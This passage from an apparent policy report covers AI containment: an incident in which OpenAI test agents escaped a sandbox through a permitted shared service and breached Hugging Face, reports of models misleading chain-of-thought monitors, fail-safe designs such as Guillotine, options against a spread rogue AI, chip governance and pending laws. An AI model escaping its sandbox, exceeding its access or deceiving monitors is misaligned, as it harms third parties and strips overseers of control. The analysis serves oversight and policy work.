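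OpenAI is therefore developing tools to find and stop tests across the whole company by task, agent or type of work. It also now expects on-call staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test if the alert counted as severe.

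Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. On 11 July, the agents were sharing Hugging Face's production credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data from one of its servers. The delay could also be longer, because OpenAI aims to send the alert within half an hour of its monitors detecting the activity, and that time is added to the 30 minutes. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

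The alerts will come partly from software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI already had such monitors, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the incident is an easy test because OpenAI's investigators had used hindsight to make their monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A future model may behave differently or write down less of its reasoning.

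OpenAI also has its own models attack the new boundaries to find weak points, which makes sense because models found flaws that its engineers had missed. But the August plan gives no figures on how often these attacks succeed, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger the rebuilt sandboxes are.

### Would an air gap have held?

Some security experts concluded that the sandbox had been too weak. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that testing such models now requires a "true air gap". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that companies should definitely consider one. Both firms sell security services, but the record mostly supports their view. When an agent tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agents got through only by using a service that OpenAI had deliberately left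 within reach.

The sandboxes were logically separated but still physically connected. The incident is therefore strong evidence against software restrictions with exceptions, at least for models that can discover new flaws. It is much weaker evidence about how an air gap would perform.

OpenAI added the shared service because agents needed software packages. An air-gapped laboratory would need them too, which gives some reason to doubt that companies would keep an air gap complete. Staff would have to carry files in and results out. A hostile model could hide something harmful in code that someone later runs on a connected computer, or it could try to persuade the person carrying the drive to help it. These routes are slower, and each crossing gives staff a chance to inspect the material. But inspection is difficult if the model is better at hiding flaws than the staff are at finding them.

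An air gap around the whole research network would also have left OpenAI's own systems exposed, because the machines the agents attacked from 13 to 19 July were on that network. Alspach describes a stricter arrangement, in which the tests run on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or to the company's other systems. That would probably have protected both Hugging Face and most of OpenAI's network. It wouldn't have made the on-call staff stop the test in June, but far less would have depended on their decision.

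Companies can also make a model less likely to attack its sandbox. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when they had more time to reason. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. In preliminary tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

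Those results may be weak evidence about tests where evaluators deliberately remove safeguards to measure what a model can do at its worst. Security depends more on isolation when the other safeguards are weaker.

### Internal models that are hard to contain

The problem may have grown since July. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said rapid progress had made unreleased models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources also said some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. If so, one of OpenAI's main repairs could become less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

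The article, published on 24 November, doesn't describe the tests. A model that escapes from a physically disconnected laboratory is much more alarming than one that ignores an instruction in an ordinary sandbox, and "contain or control" could cover either. The sources disagree about whether the problem has a technical solution, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

People at both companies are also debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the main model in the July incident was already internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. If companies do keep their best models inside, they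 will resemble the customer the SL5 draft is written for, and the lack of measures against a hostile model will become more serious.

### Physical fail-safes

If a company can't trust its software to contain a model, it can disconnect or destroy the machines. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a sandbox that includes both options. The design is for a hypervisor, the software that runs and supervises virtual machines.

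On an ordinary server, the hypervisor shares a processor and memory with the programs it supervises, so a program can sometimes learn about the hypervisor from traces the hypervisor leaves in that hardware. Guillotine would put the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory, and the model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor could pause the model, read its memory and cut its power. The model would have to go through the hypervisor to use a network, a storage device or an accelerator, and it couldn't create new programs.

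This is almost the reverse of confidential computing, so a company that wants protection against both a dishonest data centre and a hostile model would have to decide who may look inside.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model works under the normal restrictions.
2. **Probation:** the supervisor limits what goes in or out, or records more of it.
3. **Severed:** the model loses all its connections but keeps running, so that staff can examine it.
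4. **Offline:** the machines lose power, and switches physically disconnect their cables in a way that staff can reverse.
5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them by hand.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines and the equipment around them.

Seven administrators control the isolation level from a separate console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. A model would therefore have to win over five of the seven to get its isolation relaxed, and it would need the same number to stop the rest from tightening it. The software can tighten the isolation by itself but can never relax it. The console and the supervisor also exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline. A broken cable could therefore interrupt a well-behaved model, which would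 be a drawback for a company with paying customers.

The design does not specify how to recognise a misbehaving model. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a separate component and only sketch some possibilities. This gap matters because a fail-safe works only if someone or something triggers it in time. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June without any special hardware.

Some of Guillotine's rules might also have failed to stop the July agents. Guillotine systems would refuse direct connections from each other to prevent models from improving one another. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared service, so banning only direct connections wouldn't have stopped them from communicating. The design covers models that have finished training, but the agents first reached the internet during training.

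Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative because the models they fear did not yet exist in 2025. They also accept that Guillotine, which would need specially designed chips, would make models more expensive to run. They therefore want the law to require it for the riskiest models, with inspectors checking the hardware and kill switches in person, and to reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, sees the proposal as an answer to safety policies that lack robust technical enforcement. The technical controls also depend on law, since few companies would install machinery to flood their own data centres unless required to. The July incident has since prompted bills on containment, which a later section covers.

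### If the model has already spread

Cutting the power to a data centre works only if the model isn't also running somewhere else. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures such as segmenting networks, but notes that cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better wherever that is enough.

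The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. A metal-sided building without windows also weakens the pulse tenfold. The shielding that the SL5 draft requires around racks would weaken it 100,000-fold if the shielding works at the pulse's frequencies, so the best-protected AI might survive a pulse that ruined the power grid and telephone network around it.

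Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew these announcements, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The American government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.
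- **The domain name system.** This translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this option more practical. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical disconnection.** Networks meet at more than a thousand exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete shutdown is impossible on any useful timescale, because too many private links, satellites and other routes would remain.

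None of these would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. At best they would stop it from spreading and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, which they also need for banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment. Vermeer expects that a shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's wellbeing.

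He also considers using other AI programs against a rogue AI. One would compete with it for computing power, while another would find and delete it. These would do less damage than the other options, but they are speculative. A program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be effective, which makes prevention more important. He also recommends that governments plan with partners in advance, because coordinated local shutdowns could work better than a drastic act by one country.

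They would also have to know what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source was a key need because it would shape the international response. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week after the intrusion to identify the agents responsible, even though they were cooperating and could compare their records.

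## Chips and network hardware that enforce agreed rules

A government can also require manufacturers to build a rule into a chip before they sell it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its networking that reports on or restricts how people use the chip. Such mechanisms can help enforce laws but cannot replace them. For example, a chip that can prove it is in Malaysia helps a regulator only if a rule limits where the chip may be and someone enforces that rule.

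The likely attacker is also different. A company installs a sandbox or an egress limit for its own protection, but a hardware-enabled mechanism often restrains the chip's owner, who has the chip on site and can work on it indefinitely. This makes the cheap physical attacks on confidential computing even more of a problem here.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing computing power by how close they are to working. They range from chip features to administrative measures such as export controls. Four kinds come up most often in policy proposals.

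| Mechanism | Rule it could enforce | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of location | Exported chips stay in the approved country | Software versions need only engineering; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Limits on linking chips | Nobody assembles a cluster for frontier training without permission | Outside limits on cluster size need only engineering; limits built into chips are speculative |
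| Usage reports | Developers declare training runs above a threshold | Cloud providers' records are usable now; trustworthy counters on chips need research |
| Licences that expire | A chip stops working if its owner breaks the conditions of a sale or treaty | Needs research; political acceptance is speculative |

### Where a chip is

American law restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a smuggler can buy them through a company in a third country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how chips pass through many firms and countries, a route that the small American office enforcing the rules can hardly trace.

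The most practical way to locate a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because light travels only about 1,200 km in that time. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km from Singapore.

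The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might only mean that the network is congested. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

An owner who extracts the chip's key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with Intel processors, could put it in a small device near the server that responds in the chip's place while the chip runs in another country. A smuggler could also prevent the chip from responding. The rule therefore needs a consequence for failing to respond, such as an inspection or a lock that disables the chip until someone verifies its location.

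### The Chip Security Act

Eight American lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required chip makers to add location technology to their products before exporting them. Reuters also reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, had earlier planned to go further by stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

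The bill's requirements became more limited. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and deferred other measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". On-site audits would count as one, so the department could enforce the law without any location signal.

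Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the Act should call for random audits instead of "periodic" ones, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal background, but this seems right, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays the interview in which Foster made this claim.

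Other evidence supports Foster. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Trade associations first want proof that it works at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls that demand a Catch-22, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove this without deploying the technology.

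Nvidia has since begun to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. At first it would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use the tool, partly to combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

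The tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. The tool may expose an approved customer who moves chips later, but a smuggler who buys through a front company can choose not to install it.

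The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. It describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the Commerce Department may still make the choice. Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December. If that text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill this month, the requirement could take effect as late as December 2027.

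### A cap between groups of chips

Limits on communication are meant to enforce a different rule, that nobody may train a frontier model without permission. Accelerators inside a "pod" would keep their fast links, but traffic between pods would be slow. One proposal from an American government consultation would limit communication outside an approved pod to less than 1 GB per second. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without affecting other work, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

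Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators in 100 pods and wants to train a model with 1 TB of weights. Each pod holds a full copy of the weights. In every training step, each pod processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. All the pods then average their results so that the copies stay identical. The calculated changes also take up 1 TB. On an unrestricted network, a step takes ten seconds.

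Now a rule limits the traffic in or out of each pod to 1 GB per second. Each pod needs at least 1,000 seconds to send its terabyte, so a step takes about 100 times as long and a three-month training run takes about 25 years. The company would do roughly as well using only one of its 100 pods.

The same pods can still serve customers because each has a complete model and doesn't need to communicate with the others. Even if a pod wrote a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, its output would be 4 MB per second, less than half a percent of the cap. However, the cap doesn't prevent theft, because an intruder could send out the whole terabyte in 17 minutes.

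The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether the limit applied to each chip or each pod. If each chip were allowed 1 GB per second, the 100 chips in a pod could share the transfer and finish it in ten seconds, so training would take only about twice as long.

Newer training methods make the cap less effective by letting pods train separately for longer before combining their results. The distant sites that trained the INTELLECT-1 model combined theirs every 38 minutes. In the example, each combination would still take 17 minutes, but the pods would complete 228 steps in between. The three-month run would take a little over four months instead of 25 years, if each step still improved the model as much.

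A regulator could respond by lowering the cap. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A cap 100 times lower would be 10 MB per second, and the customers' text alone would use 40% of it. Pictures and video might not fit. The cap works only while training needs far more bandwidth than serving does, and the new methods are reducing that difference.

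They may not close it completely. The start-ups that Ansari mentions had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, whereas a 1 TB model has about 500 billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each. Pods that train separately also drift apart, which can waste some of their work. But companies have ordinary reasons to improve these methods, such as training across sites without a fast connection, so a regulator can't count on the methods staying inferior.

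An owner might also tamper with the software that enforces the limit. Chips with such limits built in don't exist yet. A government could limit cluster size sooner by setting conditions on data centres, but it would then need inspectors to check the cabling.

### Counting the work

Some legal duties apply only above a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Regulators rely on the developers' own figures, but a usage report could give them an independent count.

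Cloud providers can already supply a rough version, because their billing records show how many accelerators a customer used and for how long. In one set of experiments that Ansari reviews, software identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among providers. The training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could in theory have been divided into 58 jobs, each with less than 2% of the total. Billing records also don't cover companies that own their chips.

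A counter on the chip would fill that last gap. The H100 already counts its calculations and data transfers, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and an owner may be able to change them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

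Even a perfect count of training computation could mislead a regulator. A developer can train a large model without releasing it, then distill it into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. It can also use less computation in training and more afterward, by having the finished model reason for longer before it answers.

### Licences that run out

With an expiring licence, a chip holds an allowance that falls as it works, and a regulator or manufacturer tops it up with a signed message. If no message arrives before the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Of the four mechanisms, only this one can penalise a smuggler whom nobody has found.

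Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock later for a fee. RAND has described a scheme that would reduce an accelerator to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired. In another design, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each control an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

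Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for adequate defences. An attacker could try to reuse an old licence, disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a new one, or extract its secrets. Someone who stole the key for signing licences could sign their own without attacking the chips.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), combines these functions. It has a second processor beside each accelerator, a sealed enclosure around both, and rules that authorized people can update. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

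The second chip, called the guarantee processor, checks whether the accelerator's work complies with the rules. In the most robust version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the accelerator. An outside firm might be able to build this version by modifying the network card.

Two governments might agree that no company may use more than a set number of calculations to train a model without first running certain safety tests. The guarantee processors would count the calculations on each accelerator and exchange encrypted records to add up a job spread over thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. If the total passed the limit and the tests were missing, the processors could report the violation or stop the work. An inspector would learn whether the company had complied without seeing its model or data.

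An enclosure that shows visible traces of tampering is enough to verify what a company did last year. A promise about next year needs a stronger enclosure, because the owner could openly break the seals and train whatever they liked. The enclosure then has to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the owner gets in. A false alarm would be expensive, so Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare. They suggest that the whole system should add 1 to 2% to costs in typical cases, or around 5% if a regulation demands it.

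The design's proponents wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks unachievable, since Ansari described the design as still at the research stage in April 2026. The proponents roughly estimate that building the system into leading accelerators and waiting for older ones to fall out of frontier use would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034.

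### Who approves a new rule

The rules must be changeable, because a limit that makes sense for today's models may be useless in three years. But whoever can change the rules controls the chips, so Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor reject any update unless enough approvers, named in advance, have signed it. Different kinds of change could need different approvers.

For a treaty, the approvers would mainly be governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) relies on consensus among them as the main protection against abuse and considers a supermajority as an alternative. Consensus gives each approver a veto, so no government could impose a restriction on a rival, but any of them could also block a change the others thought urgent.

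Two more safeguards are limited lifetimes for updates and a baseline set of rules that serves as both a fallback and a bill of rights. If the baseline allows ordinary use, a government can't shut down another country's data centres by refusing to sign an update.

A system in which several parties jointly authorise training is still only a proposal. Ansari found no prototype, and nobody has settled who would choose the approvers or what should happen when one doesn't respond.

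The governments would also have to trust the device. Many people suspect that the American National Security Agency planted weaknesses in past encryption standards, and a similar flaw in a guarantee processor could give one country secret control of another's AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest a new design that rival countries develop together and publish, with a justification for every choice. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor. Every device would then contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Using two processors might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%.

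Finally, an international body would have to oversee chip factories and keep a register of chips and data centres, because a secret data centre full of ordinary accelerators would escape all these controls. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain, but they expect most of the danger to come from the largest models, which need far more.

### Old chips, surveillance and a single off switch

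Chips already sold have no guarantee processor. The House version of the Chip Security Act would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it probably wouldn't cover those already in a smuggler's data centre. Manufacturers could add some functions through firmware updates, and outside firms could attach hardware to existing servers, although an owner can remove attached parts more easily than built-in ones. Existing chips will also become outdated. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier training 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. But old chips can run a stolen model for much longer.

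Some mechanisms raise more serious surveillance concerns than others. A timing check reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about its work, while usage reports could expose a company's plans or a customer's private business. The guarantee processor would keep most of this information inside the enclosure, and its open design would let outsiders check for hidden spying functions. Ansari thinks the tension between privacy and verification can't be removed entirely, and a register of chips could still help an oppressive government find people it wants to stop.

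An off switch also creates a single point of attack. A hacker with the signing key, or a government that controlled it, might disable a large share of the world's AI at once, including systems that hospitals or power companies depend on. Requiring several signatures makes this harder, and a baseline ruleset would limit the damage. A mechanism that only reports location can't switch anything off, which is a good reason for Congress to have started with that kind.

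Countries that buy chips may object even if the engineering is sound. The ability to disable chips remotely would give the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure. Beijing has already denounced the inclusion of the Chip Security Act and its companion bills in the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

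### Have policy writers overlooked the hardware?

Ansari argues more broadly that almost everyone who writes about these mechanisms is a policy researcher, lawyer or political scientist, and that many proposals mention "kill switches" or "on-chip metering" without addressing whether anyone can build them, what they would cost, or which attackers they would withstand. These proposals make a bare idea sound as ready as a working product.

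The criticism applies to much of the literature but less to Petrie and Aarne, who list 25 technical requirements and discuss cooling, power and manufacturing delays. Ansari also relies on Petrie's circuit designs. Engineering assessments also go out of date quickly. For example, Ansari writes that confidential computing does not yet work across several accelerators, but Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight Blackwell chips together in their tests.

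Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need "tamper-proof" chips, only chips that show inspectors afterwards if someone has opened them. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach at nuclear sites, where it tries to detect cheating but can't prevent it. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly look for software flaws, which manufacturers already know how to make difficult to exploit. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips is implausible even for a state, which would do better to plant a flaw at the factory.

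The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as trustworthy metering and off switches, are among the least developed. They depend on very few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, making nearly all advanced chips, which lets a few governments reach almost every buyer. China is investing heavily in its own production. If it succeeds before the new hardware is ready, a rule built into TSMC's chips will not apply to the chips China makes for itself.

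## Laws that require security and containment

A statute can bind every company that trains or sells powerful models in a country, whatever hardware it uses, while a rule built into a chip binds only the people who buy that chip. A statute can require a company to build an isolated network and disclose thefts. It can also let regulators inspect the cabling, fine the company for switching off the protection, and order it to stop running a model. Several laws now do some of this for AI, but in the United States most of the stronger powers still exist only in bills.

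### Europe, California and New York

| Law | Duty to secure weights | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty applies since August 2025; the Commission can fine since August 2026 |
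| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state's attorney general enforces it; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

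The AI Act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly explains what it means. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights against criminals, insiders and any other attackers they expect. This level of protection is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL5. They keep a register of every device that stores the weights, and they encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They also treat the model as a possible insider threat and agree to use sandboxes that make it harder for the model to copy itself out. If a serious breach of this kind happens, they have five days to report it.

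The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. They may therefore not cover a model that an American company keeps purely for its own research, although that model could be the most valuable one to steal.

California requires each large developer to set out its own security promises in a written framework, and penalizes it for breaking them. The developer has to explain how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. A developer that promised only modest protection would comply as long as it kept that promise, and the law doesn't provide for routine inspections.

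SB 53 also requires a company to report unauthorised access to its weights within 15 days, but only if the access causes death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and no one was hurt, the company would apparently have no duty under this law to tell anyone. The maximum fine, $1 million, is also small. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

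### An export control on a model

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced chips to China, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The United States has also tried twice to control the export of AI models.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The department announced in May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

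The department tried again in June 2026, with export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

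The government used an order to stop a widely used model without touching any machines, which no isolated network or chip feature could have done. The order treated some users differently from others, but the company's systems couldn't tell them apart, so the government stopped far more than it intended.

Besides the chip export bills now attached to the defence bill, Congress has a bipartisan bill on AI exports to "high-risk actors", which went to the Senate Banking Committee in April (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

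### Two House bills from July

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives. Republican Jay Obernolte and five colleagues introduced the broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
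|---|---|---|
| Main security duty | Publish and follow a framework that includes the security of nonpublic weights | Keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who checks | An outside auditor every year; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier at least every six months | The Department of Homeland Security, which can inspect sites after an order |
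| Who can order a stop | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Penalty for defying the order | $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would fix some of the gaps in California's law. A company would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer choose its own standard. The department could use this power to require segmentation or an egress limit without another vote in Congress. Breaking the reporting and framework rules could cost a company $1 million a day.

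The bill's emergency powers would let the Secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The Secretary could also attach conditions, for example by letting the company run the model only with specified security measures, such as an isolated network.

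An order would normally cover fine-tuned copies of the model, as well as later models distilled from it, which no egress limit can stop.

The emergency section would also restrict the government, because it would be the only legal basis on which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat its June 2026 action on that ground, the Commerce Department would arguably have to use this procedure, which requires written reasons, a hearing and court review.

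One weakness of the bill is that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress changes it.

The FRONTIER Act also has no specific requirement to contain a model during training or testing. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for new language on containment and for a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

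The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to a containment law because it would require companies to be ready for the kind of shutdown that took OpenAI nine days in July. A company could ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending, and the request would fail if the department didn't respond within five days.

However, the bill might not have covered the July incident. Its definition of an incident excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models were being tested. A lawyer could argue that a model on another company's servers is no longer in a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it may not cover a model that a company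 has never released. That gap will matter more if companies keep their strongest models internal.

### The Senate draft, the executive order and the elections

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft, although the senators had not published it. A power to block releases would do little about a model that escapes before release, so the bill's effect on containment depends largely on whether the duty of care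 covers testing.

The executive branch has taken a lighter approach with Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. President Trump signed it a few days before Obernolte and Trahan unveiled an earlier, 269-page draft bill in June, according to Mollenkamp. A company can decline a review without breaking the law, and a later president can cancel the order without Congress.

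Federal law could also remove existing protections. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, auditing or incident reports about catastrophic risks. That would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though the word "new" makes this open to dispute. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the restriction as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress has been wary of overriding state law too broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts, while the June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

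None of these bills has become law. In early September, LegiScan's page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu and Subramanyam will then be in the majority. A new bill will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the president in September as an opponent of regulation.

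### Duties for cloud providers

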